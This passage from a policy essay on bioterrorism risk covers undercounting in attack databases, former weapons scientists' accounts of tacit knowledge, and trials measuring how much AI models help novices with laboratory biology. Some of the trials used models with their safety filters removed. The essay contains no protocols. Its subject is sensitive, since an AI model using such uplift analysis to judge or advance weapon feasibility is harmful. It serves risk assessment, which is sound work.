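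In Binder's own table, "success" means the share of events that reached an attack or attempted attack, which is 48%. On either reading, a case can count as a success without hurting anyone. START recorded deaths from the weapon itself in only 65 of the 284 attacks. Together, the 284 attacks killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845 over 35 years, though casualty figures are missing for dozens of them. Almost a tenth of the attacks were biological, and every biological attack recorded since 2011 used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from one person to another. The ten individuals who "succeeded" are therefore very weak evidence of how many people could start an epidemic.

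The rates also vary by ideology. All 22 events by anti-abortion activists reached an attack, but only two of the 22 by right-wing extremists did. This is probably because clinics reported the attacks while nobody recorded the plots that came to nothing, and because police caught most of the right-wing plotters early. A difference in weapon-making skill is unlikely to explain the gap.

The total is also a poor measure of how close anyone came to causing mass casualties. NDU Press (2018), the publisher at America's National Defense University, names three of the closest cases: the Tokyo subway attack, a Khmer Rouge poisoning in Cambodia in 1996, and the possible sabotage of the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. It finds each of them doubtful, either because the perpetrators' intent is unclear or because the casualty figures are disputed. The Bhopal gas leak killed several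 thousand people, so counting it as an attack would raise the death toll several-fold in a database that covers 1984.

### Cases that never reach the list

About half the events in the Maryland database, 309 of 593, stopped short of an attack. START knows of only 32 plots that the plotters gave up. Righetti, using case studies and surveys, estimates that among people who put a month of work into a biological attack, about a third would still be working on it after three months and 8% after a year. If that is roughly right, giving up is by far the most common outcome, and the database contains very few such cases.

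At least 12 of the 32 abandoned plots led to a conventional plot. A couple in Britain, for example, planned to use the poison ricin and then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney went from a chemical plot to an aircraft bomb in 2017 and then back to a chemical plot, which police stopped. Binder thinks that many people who carried out ordinary bombings may first have explored unconventional weapons, though nobody has shown this. If they did, the attempt rate is higher than it looks, but we still wouldn't know whether difficulty put them off or they had only been considering their options.

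Databases also miss cases that officials keep quiet. Binder's team used only public material, with no classified files or interviews with investigators. Righetti notes that American state and local authorities have no general duty to report apparently ideological crimes they have handled themselves, and that police sometimes prefer not to publicise a case. Other cases become public late, so in both updates Binder's team had to search earlier years again to find them. The low counts for the most recent years will therefore probably rise.

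Geography also distorts the list. The United States accounts for 21% of the listed events and 35% of the individuals in a companion database of perpetrators. Binder attributes the second figure mainly to the openness of American courts. A similar plotter in a country with closed trials may be listed without a name or not listed at all.

Attacks that pass for natural outbreaks are the hardest to count. The Oregon salmonella poisoning of 1984 would have been missing from any list for about a year. It is also missing from the Maryland event database, because that database starts in 1990.

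### Entries that make the totals look larger

Incident databases can also overcount. The Global Terrorism Database includes threatened as well as actual violence, so a letter full of harmless powder can meet its definition. It also counts attacks in different places separately, so one small group that poisoned ten restaurants as part of a single plan could account for as many as ten entries.

Weak reports affect a count more when the total is small. In 1998, the Chinese government attributed 22 events to one group. These make up nearly all of China's 24 events in the Maryland database and almost 4% of the world total over 35 years. Unless other sources support them, they would fail the Global Terrorism Database's requirement for a source free of government influence. The events may all have happened, but a graph of events by year would show a spike in 1998 that came from one official account.

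The database also mixes very different kinds of violence. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency, and most of those used chemical weapons. Since 2021, every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia. Binder argues that researchers have confused insurgents with terrorists for decades. A rebel army's use of chlorine on a battlefield is poor evidence of what one aggrieved person with a chatbot might do.

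Excluding ordinary crime removes cases that look much like terrorism. START classed four of the five toxin attacks aimed at American presidents since 2012 as purely criminal and left them out of its main list. Its small criminal database, which covers about a decade, records 64 deaths and at least 3,180 injuries.

### What changes when researchers count plots

Suppose two countries each have twenty terrorist plots in a decade, and police stop five in the first and fifteen in the second. A database of attacks would show fifteen in the first country and five in the second. A researcher who used it would try to explain why the first country produces three times as many terrorists, even though both had the same number of plots.

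*Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) describes a dataset that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built over nearly two decades. Counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, or about 1.4 foiled plots for every launched attack. In *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) tested whether this omission affects research on jihadism in Europe. They found that common research designs can identify different predictors of terrorism depending on whether they count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem.

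In the Maryland data, right-wing extremists look much less important if an analyst counts only attacks. They account for less than 1% of the attacks with unconventional weapons, about 4% of all events (including plots), and about 10% of the individuals in the perpetrator database. The comparison is rough because the perpetrator database goes back to 1932 and includes ordinary criminals.

Plot counts are also biased, because they depend on what police look for. The number of unconventional plots that stopped short of an attack rose and fell one to two years after Islamic State's attacks did, and Binder links those changes to stronger enforcement. A rise in recorded plots can therefore reflect more plotters or better policing. McCann's *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* (2021), which examined how authorities stopped such plots, found that many cases began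 with a search or a surveillance operation, but in others the reason is unknown. Arrests also cut plots short, just as the invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaeda's program early. Foiled plots are therefore good evidence that people try, but they reveal little about how hard the weapons are to make.

Hegghammer and Ketchley still conclude that plots are the more complete measure, and researchers are collecting data on more of them. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a project covering 121 American plots and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026) describes a newer database that includes failed and foiled events, but only for the United States. Plot databases cannot include plots that nobody noticed.

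### The ricin gap

Ricin shows how large the undercount might be. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti they believe more than ten people a year intend to use it, a thirtyfold gap.

The lower figure is less reliable than it looks. Bergen and Rowland (2013) reported for CNN that American authorities had arrested eight people between the September 2001 attacks and April 2013 for trying to make ricin for political violence, or about 0.7 a year. That rate would cut the gap to about fifteenfold. A chronology by the Californian news station KION also includes a case with no political motive, that of a Florida man who pleaded guilty in 2022 and had planned to kill his former partner. Binder's criminal database contains about 20 ricin events, mostly from a single decade. If 62% of them were American, as in the database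 as a whole, they would add more than one a year, and the gap would shrink to less than tenfold.

The higher figure is the specialists' opinion. They may know of cases that police never published, but outsiders cannot check. They were also estimating how many people *intend* to use ricin, which must include some who never acted, so part of the gap exists because the lower figure counts only incidents.

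If the specialists are right anyway, far more people are willing to use a biological poison than the public record suggests, and almost none of them have caused serious harm. That favours difficulty over lack of motive as the explanation for why serious harm is rare. Bergen and Rowland found that only two of eight people had managed to produce or obtain the poison, a rate of 25%. If another 242 people tried and failed, the rate is 0.8%. It would be a mistake to apply the same thirtyfold multiplier to viruses, because it comes from one poison in one country, and a person who wants to poison an enemy doesn't necessarily want to start a pandemic.

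### Biologists who do not attack

The best numerical argument that motive is the limiting factor is based on counting people instead of incidents. Nearly 10,000 people earn biology doctorates in the United States each year, and attacks by them are almost unknown. If lack of skill were the only obstacle, some of them should have attacked by now. Batalis made the point to Transformer in general terms: "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon."

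The strength of this argument depends on how many of those people could do it. Righetti counts only about 2,600 new American doctorates a year in relevant laboratory biology. Adding earlier graduates and other countries, and excluding people without the money, gives roughly 150,000 people worldwide. Righetti guesses that about a fifth of them could make a virus in a laboratory. Earlier estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes ranged from 40–70 people to 6,000–10,000 people in universities.

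The table shows the rule of three applied to each group, assuming for simplicity that the group stayed the same size for 25 years and that none of its members started an epidemic.

| Who could do it | Number of people | Person-years | Upper limit on attacks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates and enough money | 150,000 | 3,750,000 | 0.8 |
| The fifth of them who could make a virus | 30,000 | 750,000 | 4 |
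| Americans, higher estimate | 8,000 | 200,000 | 15 |
| Americans, lower estimate | 55 | 1,375 | About 2,200 |

For comparison, the American murder rate is 50 to 80 per million people a year. If the largest group has gone 25 years without a recognised attack, its scientists start epidemics far less often than Americans commit murder, which is strong evidence of restraint. The same record shows almost nothing about the smallest group, because a few dozen people could each be many times more likely to attack than an average American is to commit murder, and 25 years without an attack would still be unsurprising. These limits also apply only to attacks that worked and that somebody recognised.

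Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, is the obvious exception. If we count all biological attacks and accept the FBI's conclusion that he sent the letters, there is one event instead of none, which raises each limit by a little more than half.

The second reply to the argument is that biologists have shown restraint but other people might not. If training screens people for temperament, as Amodei argues, and employers and colleagues screen them again, biologists are an unusually safe group, and their good behaviour predicts little about people who got the same ability from AI. Novices who gained the skill might be no more interested in misusing it, but the record of trained biologists can't settle that because it includes no such novices.

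The perpetrator databases provide only a little evidence about the role of education. START has no education data for 393 of the 541 individuals on its list. Of the other 148, 54 had some postgraduate education, but journalists are probably more likely to mention a degree when it makes the story more alarming. A study by Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel found no evidence that education affects whether an extremist pursues chemical or biological weapons, according to Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news service. The study was exploratory and compared extremists with one another, so it can't show whether educated people are less likely to become extremists.

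Binder found 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with unconventional weapons, 203 people in total. All had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. People willing to kill in this way therefore exist outside the professions that train biologists, which supports the second reply. But they killed an average of 17 people each, and being willing to kill on that scale does not prove that someone wants to kill millions.

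The trend over time also doesn't establish that skill was never the limit. More people have biological training than in 2001, yet unconventional events of all kinds have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023) also stress in *Breaking taboos* that few militant groups pursue such weapons at all. But at Righetti's estimated rate of 0.3 attempts per million people a year, 150,000 biologists would produce one attempt every 22 years. Twice as many biologists would produce one every 11 years, and that difference might easily not show up in 25 years of records.

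## What former weapons scientists say about failure

The argument that biologists have shown restraint depends on how many of them could make a weapon, and former weapons scientists are among the best judges of that. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, spent more than a decade studying these scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she concludes that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive, and that the results rarely match the money spent. She attributes this more to the difficulty of acquiring and sharing skill than to a shortage of materials. Since 2025, several biologists and security researchers have argued that this view gives false comfort about AI.

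Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague recorded an oral history of the American and Soviet programs. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said they spoke to scientists and technicians from different stages of the work, as well as managers and administrators. She also did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had a weapons factory. Her book also covers Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, but mainly through documents and published accounts. Its first-hand testimony comes from the two superpowers' programs, so its conclusions about small secret groups rest on thinner evidence.

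### Why instructions were not enough

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's clearest example is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce. She describes it in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a recent article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The factory received detailed instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Production took five years, three of them spent adapting the instructions to the new site, and the result still differed from the original. A smallpox weapon had similar problems.

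Distinguished scientists also needed years to learn weapons work. In the 1970s, Soviet officials staffed a new institute, Vector, with leading virologists from a nearby university. The virologists took about five years to become competent, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American program, which had started with nobody to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. If these accounts are typical, a doctorate in biology is a poor guide to who could have made a military weapon, so counting everyone with a doctorate who has behaved well would overstate the evidence of restraint.

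The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell." Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) gives an example from physics. For about twenty years, Western laboratories could not match Moscow physicists' measurements of the quality of sapphire. The Russian papers mentioned a greased thread but did not make clear where the grease came from. One member of the team would sometimes run the thread across his nose or behind his ear to grease it. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, British scientists who watched a Russian colleague do this still needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

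Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, adapt a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, which people acquire only by practising.
- *Communal* tacit knowledge belongs to specialists who have worked together, and no single member has all of it.

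A chatbot can probably help most with weak tacit knowledge, because it can put into words what a busy expert left out. It can describe a bodily skill, but the user still has to practise. Communal knowledge is the hardest for a chatbot to supply, because much of it never appeared in any document a model could learn from.

### Teams, secrecy and fear

Communal knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up, even if every member remains in the field. The United States had a similar problem in the early 2000s, when it tried to remake a material for its nuclear warheads after many specialists had retired. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supported this at first, but later decided that where the important knowledge was communal, the payments had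 kept dangerous teams together.

Managers of a secret program have to divide the work and restrict who may talk to whom, to limit what a defector or spy could reveal. So a scientist with a problem may never learn that someone elsewhere in the program has solved it. Managers also choose people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with politically reliable ones, and South Africa's program put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

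Kavita Berger's 2015 review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, published by the Arms Control Association as *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons*, describes Soviet scientists who admitted that colleagues had falsified results to hide slow progress and avoid punishment. Others had followed orders they knew to be technically impossible, while KGB agents inside the institutes reported on them. One director said he had protected his staff from political interference and encouraged them to solve problems together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits people like him with much of what the program achieved.

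The American program was legal until it ended in 1969, so its scientists could talk to colleagues in universities, companies and allied countries. By the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the Soviet program, which had started twenty years before it, and this fits her argument about secrecy. But the American military never got a weapon it was happy with either, which she attributes to poor coordination and weak political support.

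### What memory and self-interest may distort

The veterans were recalling events from decades earlier, and they had reasons to slant their accounts. A retired weapons scientist who stresses how hard the work was makes his skill look rare and himself less dangerous. It is easier to blame the KGB or a bad manager than to admit to poor science. Defectors such as Ken Alibek had the opposite incentive, because they could win attention by making the Soviet program sound more advanced.

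The five-year figure for Stepnogorsk is easier to check than the Americans' figure of two decades. It is the time between two events, which documents or other witnesses could confirm or contradict. The American figure is how long it took people to feel they knew enough, though a cautious scientist may never feel that.

The way Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked her questions may also have influenced the answers. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, she asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the process, and at each stage he mentioned another skill or specialist that a group would need. By the end he had changed his mind, and American veterans did the same. His second answer is probably better because he had considered details that he skipped in the first. But most projects look harder once someone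 lists their parts, and a veteran of a state program will list what that program needed. A small group with cruder aims might not need all of it.

### What counted as failure

The political scientist Jacques Hymans raised a related objection in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book with her reply. He admired the book but complained that she never clearly defined success for a weapons program. She pointed to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the American and Soviet programs succeeded, and those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not.

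Hymans also thought her evidence implied that killing large numbers of people is easier than making a weapon an army would want. Armies need precise targeting, predictable effects and protection for their own troops, while someone killing indiscriminately does not. He cited the 1979 Sverdlovsk leak, which happened years before the Soviet Union had what the book defines as a finished anthrax weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident and that the material was still under development. Her reply defends the definition but doesn't refute Hymans's point, because the unfinished material killed at least 66 people.

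Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, pointed out that her account of Soviet mismanagement weakens another of her conclusions. She argues that genetic engineering is unlikely to produce new weapons, partly because the Soviet Union spent two decades and vast sums on it without success. Montgomery replied that a program with so many problems was a poor test of whether the science could work. Her other cases are poor tests for the same reason, including Aum, whose leaders were inept.

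Her partial answer is that any secret program has to value loyalty over competence and restrict communication, so covert groups would tend to be badly run even under talented leaders. This is plausible for an organisation of hundreds. It applies less to three people who trust each other, and hardly at all to one person working alone, who has no colleagues to keep secrets from, although that person also can't learn from a team.

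AI could weaken this link between secrecy and failure. A group that gets advice in several specialties from a chatbot needs fewer recruits, so it has less reason to divide its work. But the advice would replace the missing specialists only if what they contribute could be put into words, and the two sides disagree about how much of it can be.

### An old prediction

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in her Georgetown article that experts have been predicting the end of this barrier since the 1980s. They said that DNA synthesis, synthetic biology (the attempt to turn biology into a branch of engineering) and the gene-editing tool CRISPR would each "de-skill" biology, allowing untrained people to do what once took experts. In 2009, two political scientists described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge." Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014),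 in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, found that professional laboratories were still struggling with the steps that were supposed to have become easy.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks new tools tend to create new problems, which take skill to recognise. She expects the same of AI. A novice cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice is wrong, and even correct advice has to be adapted to a particular laboratory.

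This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were all wrong. Most were about what people would be able to do, and the absence of attacks since then could equally mean that few people wanted to carry one out. Unlike earlier tools such as gene-editing kits, a chatbot can at least suggest why an experiment failed, and its suggestions have been improving quickly. In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could ever take over the judgements that experienced biologists make by eye. In *Tacit Knowledge*, a second essay based on interviews with biosecurity professionals, Olvera considers the barrier real today but not permanent. Even the most sceptical of her interviewees expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually do much of what now takes years of practice.

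Revill and Jefferson had already taken a middle position in 2014, arguing that information technology was eroding parts of tacit knowledge but that analysts who ignored what remained would misjudge the threat. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) observed that the same kinds of organisation stressed or ignored tacit knowledge depending on which suited their goals. Promoters of synthetic biology, for example, had little reason to dwell on how much craft skill it still needed.

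### The self-taught attacker

Brent and McKelvey (2025) most directly attack the idea that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published that December, they want safety assessments to stop presuming this protection. They first argue that if tacit knowledge is what people can't put into words, it stops being tacit once somebody does. They propose breaking technical success into separate elements and asking whether a language model can describe each one.

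Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right extremist whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training. He learned from the internet, carried out difficult chemical work alone, and dealt with unexpected problems that no instructions had covered. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their RAND paper, reports their claim that this work was easily more complex than ordinary laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a published virology procedure and judged the models' guidance accurate.

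Breivik's case disproves the strongest version of the opposing view, that nobody can learn demanding technical work without a teacher. It is much weaker evidence about how often people can, because we know about him only because he succeeded, and we rarely hear about people who followed similar instructions and gave up. His success was also in chemistry, so it can't settle whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about biology. She argues that biological work often fails for reasons that are hard to identify, because organisms change and react to their surroundings. A procedure can have this problem even if it has few steps, and one with many steps can still be forgiving.

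The test of AI models has a similar gap. It showed that models could produce good instructions, but nobody in the test had to follow them. The result therefore doesn't contradict Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who denies that good instructions are enough. However, AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, so any help they could give then understates what they can give now.

In an article with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Brent and McKelvey wrote that "some individuals and groups do face barriers," such as access to the right laboratories, but that those barriers were "falling apart." Hiebert quotes the article in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*.

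### How much skill is enough

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, biologists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, made a different argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), written with four others. They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and is a real obstacle for novices, but they object to treating all laboratory skills as equally hard to learn. They estimate that simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while running a whole procedure and recognising common mistakes take weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

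They then argue that the simplest form of biological misuse needs only the basic skills. Many people have those skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some teenagers have edited the genes of bacteria at home. If they are right, the Soviet experience is largely irrelevant, because an attacker could avoid the work that took Soviet scientists years.

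The two sides agree on more than the word "myth" suggests. SecureBio's estimate that adapting a procedure takes months to years fits the three years that Stepnogorsk needed. Both sides also cite iGEM, a student competition in which teams engineer organisms. Jefferson and colleagues used it to show how hard the work is, since professors guided the teams and one student gave up laboratory work because there was no time to learn the basics. SecureBio, noting that 7,500 young people take part each year, cites it as evidence that they become competent quickly. Both can be right, because students who learn fast with a professor's help might learn slowly, or not at all, without it.

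The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether basic skills alone are enough to carry out a mass-casualty attack. SecureBio states as a premise that they are, and its scientists have good reason not to publish the details that would prove it, so outsiders have to take the claim partly on trust. "Misuse" also covers a wide range of harm. Evidence that basic skills are enough for an attack like the Rajneeshee poisonings, which killed nobody, would do little to show that they are enough for one that kills thousands.

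### From a Cold War arsenal to a small attack

Soviet planners wanted tons of anthrax, in weapons that could be stored for a war and carried by missiles. Much of the trouble the veterans describe came from those demands. A group that wanted to cause one outbreak would not need an arsenal or the approval of generals, and it would have better equipment and more published science than anyone had in 1975. In these respects, the interviews make a small attack today seem harder than it would be.

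In other respects they understate the difficulty, because the Soviet scientists had salaries, legal protection inside their own country, and experienced colleagues who could travel to a struggling factory and help. A small group today would have none of these. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also complains that recent assessments concentrate on the earliest stage of a weapon's development, though every later stage needs different skills. This objection applies to SecureBio's argument if "basic skills" covers only the early work.

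The interviews are therefore strong evidence that a state cannot acquire a biological arsenal just by collecting documents and hiring good biologists. They are moderate evidence that a large covert group would struggle for similar reasons, and Aum's experience supports this. They provide little evidence either way about one capable person with a modern AI system, and almost none about chemical weapons, for which Breivik's example is more informative.

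### Observations that would separate the views

Both sides can explain the past, so better evidence has to come from cases where they predict different things.

| Observation | If tacit knowledge is a strong barrier | If it is a weak barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Novices attempt harmless laboratory work with good written or AI advice but no teacher | Most get stuck, even when the advice is correct | Many finish after some weeks of practice |
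| Researchers record where the novices fail | Mostly in carrying out the work and judging the results | Mostly through errors that better advice would correct |
| Trained biologists move alone into an unfamiliar specialty | They need a year or more, or a mentor | They manage within weeks or months |
| A laboratory repeats another's work from documents alone | Long delays until someone from the first laboratory visits | Short delays, with or without a visit |
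| Investigators examine failed plots whose members had sound information | Many such plots, which failed at the practical work | Few such plots; most members were misinformed, gave up or were arrested |

The comparison between laboratories would most closely resemble the Stepnogorsk case, and researchers could repeat it as AI improves. If AI were removing the barrier, the advantage of a personal visit should shrink from year to year. Studies of novices address the current worry about lone attackers more directly, but they need a comparison group without AI, since a novice who succeeds with AI might have done so with a textbook alone.

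Researchers can't ethically test SecureBio's central premise directly, because they would have to attempt the misuse, so they have to use harmless tasks instead. A sceptic can object that the real work would be harder than these tasks, while someone more worried can reply that a determined attacker would practise longer than a volunteer.

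## Trials that test whether AI removes the old barriers

Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshee leaders and the Soviet weapons scientists all worked without AI, so their histories can't show how much it would have helped them. Even if police someday arrest someone who used a chatbot to work on a weapon, they can find out how far that person got, but not how far they would have got without the chatbot.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing people who use AI with people who don't. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random and give everyone the same tasks. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in most other ways, so a difference in their results is probably due to AI. The trial can measure how much AI changes the success rate on those tasks, but it can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, so turning its result into a yearly risk requires separate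 estimates.

The early studies tested planning on paper. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 made their answers at most slightly more accurate than the internet alone did, and the difference could have been due to chance. The RAND study by Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. They also provide little evidence about laboratory work, where former weapons scientists say many of their failures occurred.

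By early 2025 AI models scored very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

The research group Active Site tested this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier public studies of laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. Righetti, whose model of epidemic risk appears earlier, was a senior author.

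The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, so these "novices" were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five harmless tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

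The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The assessors didn't know which group the work came from. The researchers had publicly registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more flattering one later. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

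The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The P value was 0.759, which means if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group | Ratio of success rates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
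| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| One basic task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was on one basic task, which AI users also completed about six days sooner. That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly. The P value of 0.025 overstates the strength of this evidence, because it was one of many comparisons and because excluding the other participants may have undone the balance that random assignment created between the groups.

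### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result could easily have been reversed. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Both the researchers and the people they surveyed overestimated how many novices would finish and how much AI would help. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four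 times as many as each group had.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is the trial's most useful estimate, although they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. Amodei suggested that models were perhaps already doubling or tripling the chance of success by mid-2025. For harmless tasks like these, the interval includes a doubling but not a tripling.

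AI users also got further on the tasks they didn't finish. They had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, though the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Under the model of partial progress, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. With more time, AI users might have finished some of these tasks.

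Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show good technique. Heavier AI users did no better on the basic task than lighter users.

These results give each side in the dispute over tacit knowledge only partial support. Very few novices completed the whole sequence, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written advice is not enough. But more than half of the internet group completed the basic task without a teacher or AI, though the researchers had expected it to be hard for people without a mentor.

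### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A natural reading of the trial was that the models gave novices enough information, but the novices lacked the hands-on skill to use it. SecureBio and RAND tested that reading by checking the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on the only task that the AI group completed less often than the internet group.

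Participants had to make some choices on a computer before they began the practical part of this task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. A recount changed the picture of where the AI group's attempts ended, because many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, and the notebooks showed that some then used the wrong ones.

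| Outcome on this task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials in their last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only them raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21% to as much as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given wrong advice. More people failed this task with a bad plan than with a good one, so lack of manual skill can't be the whole explanation. It is probably still part of it, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

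The recount's share of planning errors may not apply to the other tasks, because SecureBio and RAND chose this part of the trial expecting AI to be especially useful there. Their figures also cover only the AI group. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so novices may make many of these mistakes with or without AI. Mak had also co-written SecureBio's essay against the tacit-knowledge barrier, published nine days earlier, though the notebook counts don't depend on anyone's view of that dispute.

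More importantly for current risk, AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made. They also handle badly worded questions much better, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask.

As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who arrived at a good plan in 2025 may also have been more capable in the lab. But gains can compound when a project has several stages. If better advice doubled the success rate at each of three independent stages, it would multiply the chance of finishing the whole project by eight.

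Neither calculation can replace a second trial, because a correct answer helps only if the user trusts it and follows it properly. The second trial would also have to repeat the internet group, since free online material changes and ordinary search engines now give AI answers unless someone blocks them. It could find a large effect, but for now that is a prediction.

### Larger gains on a computer

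Novices gained much more from AI when they only had to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet.

That figure is an odds ratio, so it makes the change sound somewhat larger than it was. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

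Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight tests. On a virology test they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without AI and 22.2% for experts. They beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but this comparison favours the novices because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Most of the written-test results also come from ten people who each answered many questions, and some participants had tested language models before.

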